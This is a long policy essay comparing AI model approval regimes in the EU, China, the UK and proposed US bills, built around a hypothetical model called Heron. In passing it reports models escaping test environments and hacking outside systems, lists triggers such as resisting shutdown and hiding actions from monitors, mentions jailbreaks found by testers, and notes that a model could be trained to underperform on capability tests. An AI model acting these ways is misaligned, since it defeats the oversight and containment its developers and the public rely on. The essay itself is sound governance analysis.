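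The companies may also have a defence based on timing, because the Hugging Face breach and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July took place before 2 August. The duties already applied then, but the Commission could not impose fines until that date.

If the companies win, the Commission will have little control over Heron before release. Even if the Commission wins, it may not hear about an accident promptly. The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's engineers saw the suspicious traffic in May but did not understand it until July, so this deadline would not have made them report much sooner.

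The Commission also has to consider how the United States will react. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase tension between the two. Researchers and campaigners have still urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management group, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

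### China: officials must accept a public service before it opens

China's main rules apply when a service reaches the public. Several ministries issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for people in mainland China, but not research and development or business uses that do not serve the public directly. A Chinese company could train Heron, let its engineers use it and supply it to a factory for internal work without filing anything under the Measures, although other laws on data and cybersecurity would still apply.

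Before opening a Heron chatbot to the public, the company would have to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. This requirement applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. The company would submit its assessment report with the filing, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a 2024 technical document.

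China's "filing" process for generative AI services works more like approval than notification. Officials review the application and can ask for changes, and the company is not supposed to open the service until they accept the application. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the system under "authorisation, registration and licensing" in its entry *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

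The CAC had registered 439 services by the end of June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). Local offices had recorded another 233 applications that used a registered model through a programming interface or similar connection. A government can evidently run an approval system for hundreds of AI services, but these totals do not show how thoroughly officials examined each one or how many companies gave up.

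### What Chinese officials test for

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes the assessment in detail. Its title, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), is the same as that of the 2024 document. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft the 2025 standard, along with government institutes and universities.

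The standard lists 31 types of risk. It classes eight as violations of socialist core values, such as pornography, incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image and the promotion of terrorism. Nine concern discrimination. The others include infringing intellectual property, defaming people, violating privacy and giving inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine and finance.

Heron's developer would start with the training data, which should not come from any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The company would then build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update it every month. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of these risks.

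A separate test checks when Heron refuses to answer. The company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set has to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that refused all political questions would fail.

Very little of this measures catastrophic risk. The list has no category for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, or for loss of control. The standard does not require a question about making a pathogen, though an assessor could perhaps include one under "other content prohibited by laws". The standard gives priority to political content and discrimination, requiring at least 50 questions for each type of risk in these areas, or 850 in total. The remaining 14 types need at least 20 each, or 280 in total.

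The pass mark also suits common, limited harms better than rare disasters. If an assessor sampled 1,000 answers, Heron could give 100 prohibited ones and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults or false rumours, but a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon once in ten attempts would be extremely dangerous. Testing individual answers also would not show whether Heron could break into a network when running as an agent.

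Some of the standard's requirements would still help against severe risks. Developers must check their models regularly for backdoors, keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users, and prepare emergency measures. They must also repeat their safety assessment in-house after an important update. But the standard's American translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

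Chinese authorities have partly addressed catastrophic risks. In the 2024 technical document, they told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but they set no test or pass mark for doing so.

Some Chinese experts want more. In November 2026 a group led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed, but the report does not represent any government's position.

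Of the three, China therefore has the strongest power to stop a public launch, and it uses that power mainly to control content. A Chinese filing is poor evidence that a model does not pose the catastrophic risks that worry American and European officials.

### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. Its staff test whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical or biological weapons, whether the models could escape human control, and how well their safeguards resist attack.

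The institute began this work with no legal right to examine models. Companies gave it access voluntarily, after leading developers promised to cooperate on safety at international summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. If the institute asked to test Heron, the developer could refuse, offer an older version or launch before the tests finished. If the institute found something alarming, it could warn the company and ministers but not order a delay.

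In December 2025 the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, although they were becoming harder to find. It took about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. In 2026 it was among the testers who found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before the launch.

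The Fable tests are a good argument for the voluntary approach. The institute took part in testing before release even though it had no power to demand access, while the Commission, which had a detailed law, spent the spring asking for access to Mythos. Companies may be more willing to show an unfinished model to specialists who can help fix it than to officials who can fine them. The voluntary approach is weakest when a company expects bad results or is in a hurry to launch, because it then has the most reason to refuse.

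In its response to a consultation on AI and cyber security, the UK government said it would place "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". Labour had first made this commitment in its 2024 election manifesto, and the government repeated it in the King's Speech that July. Ministers had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

### Heron in each jurisdiction

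The table shows what would happen if Heron's developer followed each set of rules. The British column describes the institute's voluntary arrangement.

| | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training run** | The company notifies the Commission of the expected computation | The company files nothing under the generative AI rules | The company has no duty to tell the institute |
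| **Internal deployment** | Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies | The company files nothing under the generative AI rules | The institute can test Heron if the company agrees |
| **General release** | The company submits a Model Report by the release date | The company completes an assessment and filing before launch | The institute can test Heron if the company agrees |
| **Open-weight release** | The company owes the same report | The rules cover public services, so publishing weights alone may fall outside them | The institute can test Heron if the company agrees |
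| **Public body** | The Commission, through its AI Office | The Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices | The AI Security Institute |
| **Power to stop** | The Commission can have Heron restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU | Officials can decline the filing or suspend the service | The institute has none |
| **If the public body says nothing** | The release goes ahead | The public service stays closed | The release goes ahead |

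The biggest gap in all three systems comes before release. A company could train Heron and use it internally for months without needing approval from any of these public bodies, even though the incidents of 2026 happened during testing. The EU comes closest to covering this period, because the Commission may at least learn about the training run in advance.

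## What would approval written into law look like?

A statute could replace the improvised federal reviews of 2026 with published criteria, deadlines and a route of appeal. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on the subject, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a proposal. Under the four most detailed designs, a release normally goes ahead unless someone stops it, and none requires approval before every release. So a lot depends on who can stop a release, on what evidence and how quickly.

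California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but neither makes a company wait for permission. Illinois's SB 315 also requires third-party audits, unlike the other two laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Amodei supported disclosure laws of this kind but now thinks transparency alone is not enough.

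### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, is the most developed of the bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June. IAPP's *A view from DC* observed that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto. The July bill includes a power to stop a model, but only in an emergency.

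The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Heron, which took 4 × 10^25 operations in the European example, would not be covered. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise this threshold but not lower it. Preventing the under secretary from lowering it seems a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computation, so a dangerous model may need fewer operations in future.

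A developer's duties depend on its size. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model by the time the model is deployed, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If the company has had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, it must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance. If it has had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, it must hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the under secretary.

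The annual auditor checks whether the company kept its own promises, while the verification organisation judges whether those promises were good enough. Under the bill, the model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. In the earlier example, Heron would fail because it would bring $15 billion in benefits and $20 billion in expected harm. With another $3 billion of safeguards that halved the risk, it would pass. The standard sets no upper limit on risk, so if Heron's benefits were worth $50 billion, it could pass with twice the original chance of a catastrophe.

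The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from other sources, but other general-purpose AI models don't count as sources. Heron's developer therefore couldn't defend the model's answers about pathogens by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same ones.

The verifier can't delay a release, but it must report at least every six months, to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill sets no penalty if the company replies that it will do nothing, although the under secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances.

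The bill's closest equivalent to a permit is a registration requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has paid a fee and filed a current statement of its owners, addresses and contacts, which includes nothing about whether the model is safe.

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would usually start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company must normally have a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and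 a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

How often the secretary could use this power depends on what "imminent" means. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". On that reading, a model could fail the verifier's test for months while the government had no power to restrict it. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A secretary could argue that the risk is present once a model could help with an attack, even if nobody is planning one. Congress should settle in the text which reading applies.

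The bill would also make these orders the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use an export control letter for that purpose.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so.

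The bill covers an AI system only if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices, and the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A model used only internally would probably fall outside the bill, however capable it was.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that an incident has already occurred outside structured testing. The incident could be unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage, or it could be a model resisting a shutdown, hiding what it was doing from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The last three need not have hurt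 anyone, so the secretary might be able to act on an early warning. But if tests showed that Heron was dangerous, the secretary would still have to wait for an incident outside testing.

It is unclear whether the bill would cover an escape like the one that affected Hugging Face. The bill excludes tests, and the models were being tested when they escaped. But it defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and a model that has broken into another company's computers has left that environment.

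Once the secretary issues an order, the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused and the order stands. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. The model therefore stays off if the secretary does nothing, unlike under the FRONTIER Act, where official inaction eventually allows it back on.

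### What the two companies propose

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, the day President Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews. The company wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent institution and, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment, to require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

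Congress would also set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI also writes that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one laboratory. That is hard to reconcile with leaving every release to the company that built the model. The proposal is more consistent if representative government is meant to make the general rules and companies to apply them. But even then, a company that rejected CAISI's advice would mainly face bad publicity. Another suggestion would require federal agencies to avoid frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, which might matter more commercially.

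Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, also from June, would give the government more power. It would apply to any developer that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Heron would be well over this threshold. Each developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of it.

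A government agency could then act if the developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator did not have enough time or access, or if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, forbid the developer from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

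Three of the four grounds concern the quality of the review. An official could act on them without proving that a model is dangerous, which makes them much easier to apply and gives the company a good reason to let the evaluator finish.

Anthropic offers several ways to limit the agency's power, which legislators could combine. The agency might have to rely on the four grounds rather than its own view of the risk. It might also have to ask a court for every remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary restriction before going to court, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

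In October Anthropic took a draft bill to members of Congress. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, which relied on a report in Politico, the bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. The company told Bloomberg that the bill represented its June proposals. But "imminently" sounds like a stricter test than the June version's "significant risk", and could cause the same difficulty as in the FRONTIER Act.

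| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million of computing power, offered to others by a company earning $500 million from it | The most capable frontier models | More than 10^25 operations, from a company with large AI revenue or spending |
| **Who examines them** | A licensed private verifier, for the largest developers | Nobody before release; Homeland Security after an incident | CAISI, as well as private assessors | An independent evaluator, and an agency that reviews the reports |
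| **Standard of danger** | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; an order needs an imminent catastrophic risk | An incident must have occurred | None that blocks a release | A significant risk of catastrophe, or an inadequate review |
| **Who can stop what** | The commerce secretary can halt development, internal use or deployment | The homeland security secretary can shut down a system in service | Nobody can stop a release | The agency, or a court at its request, can block new deployments and restrict existing ones |
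| **Main deadline** | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | Five days to answer a company's request | A period that Congress sets for each evaluation | A set period for a court to uphold a temporary restriction |
| **If the deadline passes** | The order lapses | The order stands | The company may release | The restriction ends |

### Heron on day 30

Suppose the developer trains Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations, enough to fall under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework, and gives evaluators access 30 days before the planned general release. On day 20, an evaluator finds that Heron can complete most of a simulated attack on an electricity company's network. She thinks Heron may help with a serious real attack, but she needs until day 44 to find out whether it can beat a network that people are actively defending. The developer thinks its safeguards are good enough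 and wants to release Heron on day 30.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, she works for CAISI. If Congress has set a 30-day deadline, the developer can launch Heron once the deadline passes. She can warn the developer and recommend more safeguards, but nobody can delay the launch on the grounds that her work is unfinished. Even if she had finished on time and concluded that Heron was dangerous, the developer could have launched it, but would have had to publish her findings.

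Under the FRONTIER Act, she works for a licensed verifier. The bill has no review period before a release, so Heron can go on sale on day 30 or earlier. She has to refer Heron to the commerce secretary within 72 hours if she determines it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but so far she only suspects it might. The secretary can also act without her referral. If officials hear of the simulated attack and the secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent risk, a provisional order on day 30 would keep Heron off the market until day 75 at the latest, which would give her time to finish. If the company asked for a hearing at once, the secretary would have to decide within 30 days, and the provisional order would lapse a week after that decision. To keep Heron off the market for longer, the secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

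Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could also argue that the evaluator did not have enough time, even if it could not show that Heron poses a significant risk. The strength of that argument depends on whether Congress requires an independent evaluation of each new model or only a review of the company's six-monthly risk report. In the version with court enforcement, the agency would sue. If the law allowed a temporary restriction, the company could not release Heron while the judge considered the case. Otherwise Heron could launch on day 30 unless the agency quickly won an injunction.

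In all three cases Heron launches on day 30 if officials do nothing. The FRONTIER Act gives the secretary strong powers, but if nobody in the secretary's office is willing to sign a preliminary determination by day 30, the result for the public is the same as under OpenAI's proposal, which gives nobody the power to stop Heron. Under an approval law, Heron would instead stay in the laboratory until somebody signed, even if the evaluator had found nothing wrong and the only reason for the delay was that the evaluator was ill.

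The better default depends on how worrying the unfinished review's findings are. Suppose the evaluator estimates a 10% chance that releasing Heron on day 30 would lead to a $20 billion attack, which finishing the review would prevent. The expected loss from releasing Heron is then $2 billion. If waiting two weeks costs $300 million, waiting is clearly worthwhile, and it remains so as long as the chance is above 1.5%. If the evaluator had found nothing alarming and the chance was only 0.1%, the same wait would cost $300 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million.

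A law that treats every late review alike will therefore often produce the wrong result. Reviews are also more likely to run late when an evaluator finds something alarming and has to investigate further, so a rule that releases every model whose review is late would let through a large share of the worrying ones. Congress could instead allow one short extension when an evaluator files a specific written concern, and let the release go ahead when the review is late only because the agency is short of staff.

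American medicines law uses both defaults. A company can usually start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency objects. But it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. The difference makes sense because a trial exposes fewer people than general sale and is easier to stop. For the same reason, a limited release of Heron might go ahead if the deadline passed without an answer, while an open-weight release would have to wait for one.

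The law would also have to say when the review period starts. If it starts when the company applies, a company that expects release by default when the period ends can gain by sending the model late and answering questions slowly. If the model instead stays blocked until the agency answers, the agency has little reason to hurry, especially if the public would blame its officials for an attack but would never notice a delay. Starting the period when the evaluator has full access, and pausing it whenever the company withholds something, would stop the company from gaining by stalling but wouldn't give the agency a reason to hurry.

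### Agency, private verifier or court?

The best argument for review by a government agency is that the government knows and owns things that private evaluators don't. OpenAI lists classified intelligence, expertise in defence against biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers. An official who knows which electricity networks a hostile state has already entered can judge Heron's simulated attack better than a private tester. An agency also doesn't depend on the developer for business. Even Anthropic, which expects to start with independent evaluators, thinks a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluators' work and might eventually replace them.

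But an agency works for an administration with political interests, and it has to compete with AI companies for staff. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on new duties gradually because of this competition. If Congress required an evaluation of every frontier model before CAISI was able to do the work, most reviews would run late, and most releases would depend on the law's default for late reviews.

Supporters of licensed private verifiers think the verifiers could keep up with the technology better. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the act the most promising proposal so far. He prefers it to a law with detailed technical standards because verifiers could change their methods as capabilities changed. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, wants verifiers to compete with one another and to be accountable for real-world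 outcomes.

The bill does part of this. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to look for problems, though it may also encourage them to fill their reports with warnings to protect themselves. But the bill shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by a verifier's wilful misconduct, which must be proved by clear and convincing evidence. The shield does not cover developers, so victims could still try to sue the company that built the model.

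The developer would also choose its verifier. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, praised it for focusing on a "handful of companies" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. That focus is good for small developers, but if only five companies need verifiers, a verifier that offends one of them may lose a fifth of its possible customers. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the good ones to developers at random. It also suggests paying them from a common fund. Both ideas would improve the FRONTIER Act.

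There may not be enough good verifiers at first. Anthropic accepts that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, said that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must hire a verifier within a year of the under secretary first licensing one with room for a client. If no applicant is good enough, or the administration is slow to license one, that duty doesn't begin.

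A court is harder for a president or a company to influence, and both sides can present evidence to it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary acts first, and a company can overturn a final order only by persuading a federal judge that it is arbitrary or unlawful. Before the final order, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Under Anthropic's court option, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could restrict a model for long. That would protect companies better against a bad order, but it would protect the public less well if the judge were slow or didn't understand the evidence. Judges also can't test models themselves, so they would depend on the same evaluators as everyone else.

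These bodies are better at different parts of the job, so a law could sensibly use all of them. Evaluators inside and outside government could test Heron, an agency could hold it back for a few weeks based on their evidence, and a court could decide whether a longer restriction was justified. The FRONTIER Act is already fairly close to this arrangement. Its main weakness is that a developer can release a model before either the government or a licensed verifier has examined it.

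### Where the bills stand

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in the full House in December. Instead, Trahan spent part of November rewriting the bill, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that he had not agreed to the changes.

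The July version would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The biggest change in Trahan's new version is that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. This is closer to Anthropic's position than to OpenAI's, since OpenAI wants a single national framework. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

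Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, posted a bill on his Senate website in July 2026 that would put an AI Risk Board in charge, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety. This definition avoids a compute threshold that could become outdated, but someone has to test a model to know whether the law covers it. On 29 September a Republican objection blocked a separate Warner bill for an AI Safety Board. Warner promised to keep trying, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

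The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes well beyond requiring approval. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If Heron had one of the listed traits, releasing it would be illegal even with a favorable report from an evaluator.

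Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both houses, but with 56 senators they will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. They may get those votes, since Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. President Trump, who has resisted limits on the industry, could veto any bill Congress passes.

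## Should a training run need approval, or only a release?

Most of the laws and bills described so far take effect only when a company releases a model. Some people want public control to begin earlier, by requiring companies to get permission to train. The events of 2026 are a good reason for officials to check a company's security and its internal use of models before any release, but a weaker reason to make officials predict, before training, whether a model will be dangerous.

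### What can go wrong before release

A thief could copy Heron's parameters during training, and nobody could recall the copy. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop cybercrime gangs and disloyal insiders. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing parameters from American companies. He suggests that Congress make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models, which would be sensible even if no such thefts are happening.

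Models can also do harm while a company tests them. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents that hacked into other companies in the summer of 2026 did so from supposedly secure environments inside OpenAI and Anthropic. By November, the office of the Governor of California was citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

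A veto over release would have come too late to prevent these escapes, and a veto over training might not have prevented them either. An official who approved a run because the company's forecasts looked harmless would have had no particular reason to inspect the test environment. Approval would have helped only if it had depended on how well the company could contain and monitor the model, and if someone competent had kept watching after the run began.

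The company could also use Heron to build its successor before any regulator had seen either model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much models speed up AI development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and taken part in more than 90% of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. If Heron had a hidden flaw, its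 successor might inherit it long before a release review.

Officials can also refuse permission more easily before training starts. Once the company has spent $1 billion and has customers waiting, officials will be under pressure to approve the release.

### What officials can't know in advance

The main objection to requiring approval for training is that an application to train Heron would contain little evidence about what Heron could do. Companies can forecast a model's loss (its average error in predicting text), but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was "not at all clear a priori" which capabilities would appear at which level. OpenAI's recent models have much lower losses than GPT-4 and turned out to be extremely good at mathematics and hacking. An official who had seen only the forecast would have known that the models would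 predict text better, but not that they would gain these skills.

A finished model should always give officials better evidence than a plan. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose companies propose 20 large training runs in a year, and one of them would produce a dangerous model. Officials who have only the plans might catch that one half the time and wrongly refuse 10% of the others, so they would block about four harmless runs for every dangerous one. Officials who could test finished models might catch the dangerous one 90% of the time and wrongly refuse 5% of the rest, so they would block about one harmless model for every dangerous one.

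Approval could also slow research. In August 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called a proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices known for their queues (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). He said models would wait in line for their tests and China would win. He was talking about approval before release, but a queue before training could be more expensive because it might leave reserved chips idle. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day. A company could avoid some of the cost by applying while still planning the run, or by using the chips for something else.

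Anthropic has since shown that a leading company can tolerate a delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would postpone pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. The company wanted stronger safeguards before it trained a more capable model, and it continued its smaller experiments in the meantime. Anthropic chose the timing itself, which makes a delay much easier to bear. But it waited because of the state of its safeguards, which an outside official could also have inspected before training.

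On Sacks's point about China, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and techniques. An American slowdown would therefore slow China as well. The article predicts that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. Longer waits before release would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy.

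If those estimates are about right, a training veto would shrink the American lead more than a release veto would. But delaying release wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside a company, which people worried about automated research want to control.

### How notice could become approval

Belfield's scheme deals with the uncertainty by adding requirements only as models become more dangerous. At the first stage, companies would have to give notice of a run. At the middle stage, they would have to submit a safety case for the run itself, as nuclear plant operators do for their plants. It would cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, the company's security, and its plans for testing, and independent assessors could review it. At the last stage, companies would need the regulator's approval, which it would refuse if it wasn't satisfied that the risks were low enough.

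He compares this last stage with the permission that regulators require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He expects the extra burden to be small, because companies already plan such expensive runs carefully, and only a few companies carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each. The government could allow only participating companies access to large numbers of advanced chips, and it could halt any unreported run.

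The comparisons are apt because a rocket or an experiment can hurt people before anyone has sold anything, and the events of 2026 showed that a model in testing can too. They are less useful for forecasting, because a launch regulator knows how much fuel the rocket carries and where it should go, and a biosafety committee usually knows which organism the researchers will use, but nobody knows in advance what Heron will be able to do. Still, a high-containment laboratory gets permission partly because its airlocks and filters work, whatever its researchers discover. Heron's developer could similarly have to show that its systems would contain a model much more capable than it expects to build.

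### Before, during and after the run

Before the run, a regulator could inspect the computing cluster where the company will train Heron and check who can copy the parameters, whether test agents can reach the internet, and how quickly staff can shut everything down. It could also read the results from smaller trial models and agree on a schedule of tests with the company. If the security was poor, the regulator could refuse permission without predicting anything about Heron.

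During the run, the regulator could compare Heron's loss with the forecast and have evaluators test the checkpoints. Permission might lapse if the loss fell much faster than the company expected, or if a checkpoint passed a hacking test that the company had predicted the model would fail. The company would then have to strengthen its safeguards before continuing. Conditions like these would make the regulator's job much easier than if it had to make a single decision at the start.

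The chips themselves might eventually do some of the checking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors its work. This processor could confirm that a run had stayed under a limit without revealing how the company trained the model. It could also block computations above a certain size that lacked a valid licence, or stop training if the model exceeded a set score on a dangerous-capability test. The paper acknowledges that several technical problems remain, and that a developer might deliberately train a model to score low on the test. Embedded inspectors, like the outside evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit, would be available sooner. Amodei has also proposed requiring a risk assessment before each training run and another before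 internal use.

After the run, the next decision is whether staff may use Heron for their own work. This is probably the best point for a veto, because officials could examine a real model before the company used it to build another. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training before it lets a new model speed up further development, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), and Amodei wants a law requiring pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations. Two weeks may be enough to repeat some tests, but it is too short for the sort of laboratory trial that left Anthropic uncertain about biological risks. The longer pause would give outside evaluators a real chance to test the model, but it would delay development much more.

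A waiting period that starts when training ends is easy to get around, because engineers often begin using checkpoints before then. The rule would have to apply from the first time staff gave any version of Heron real work.

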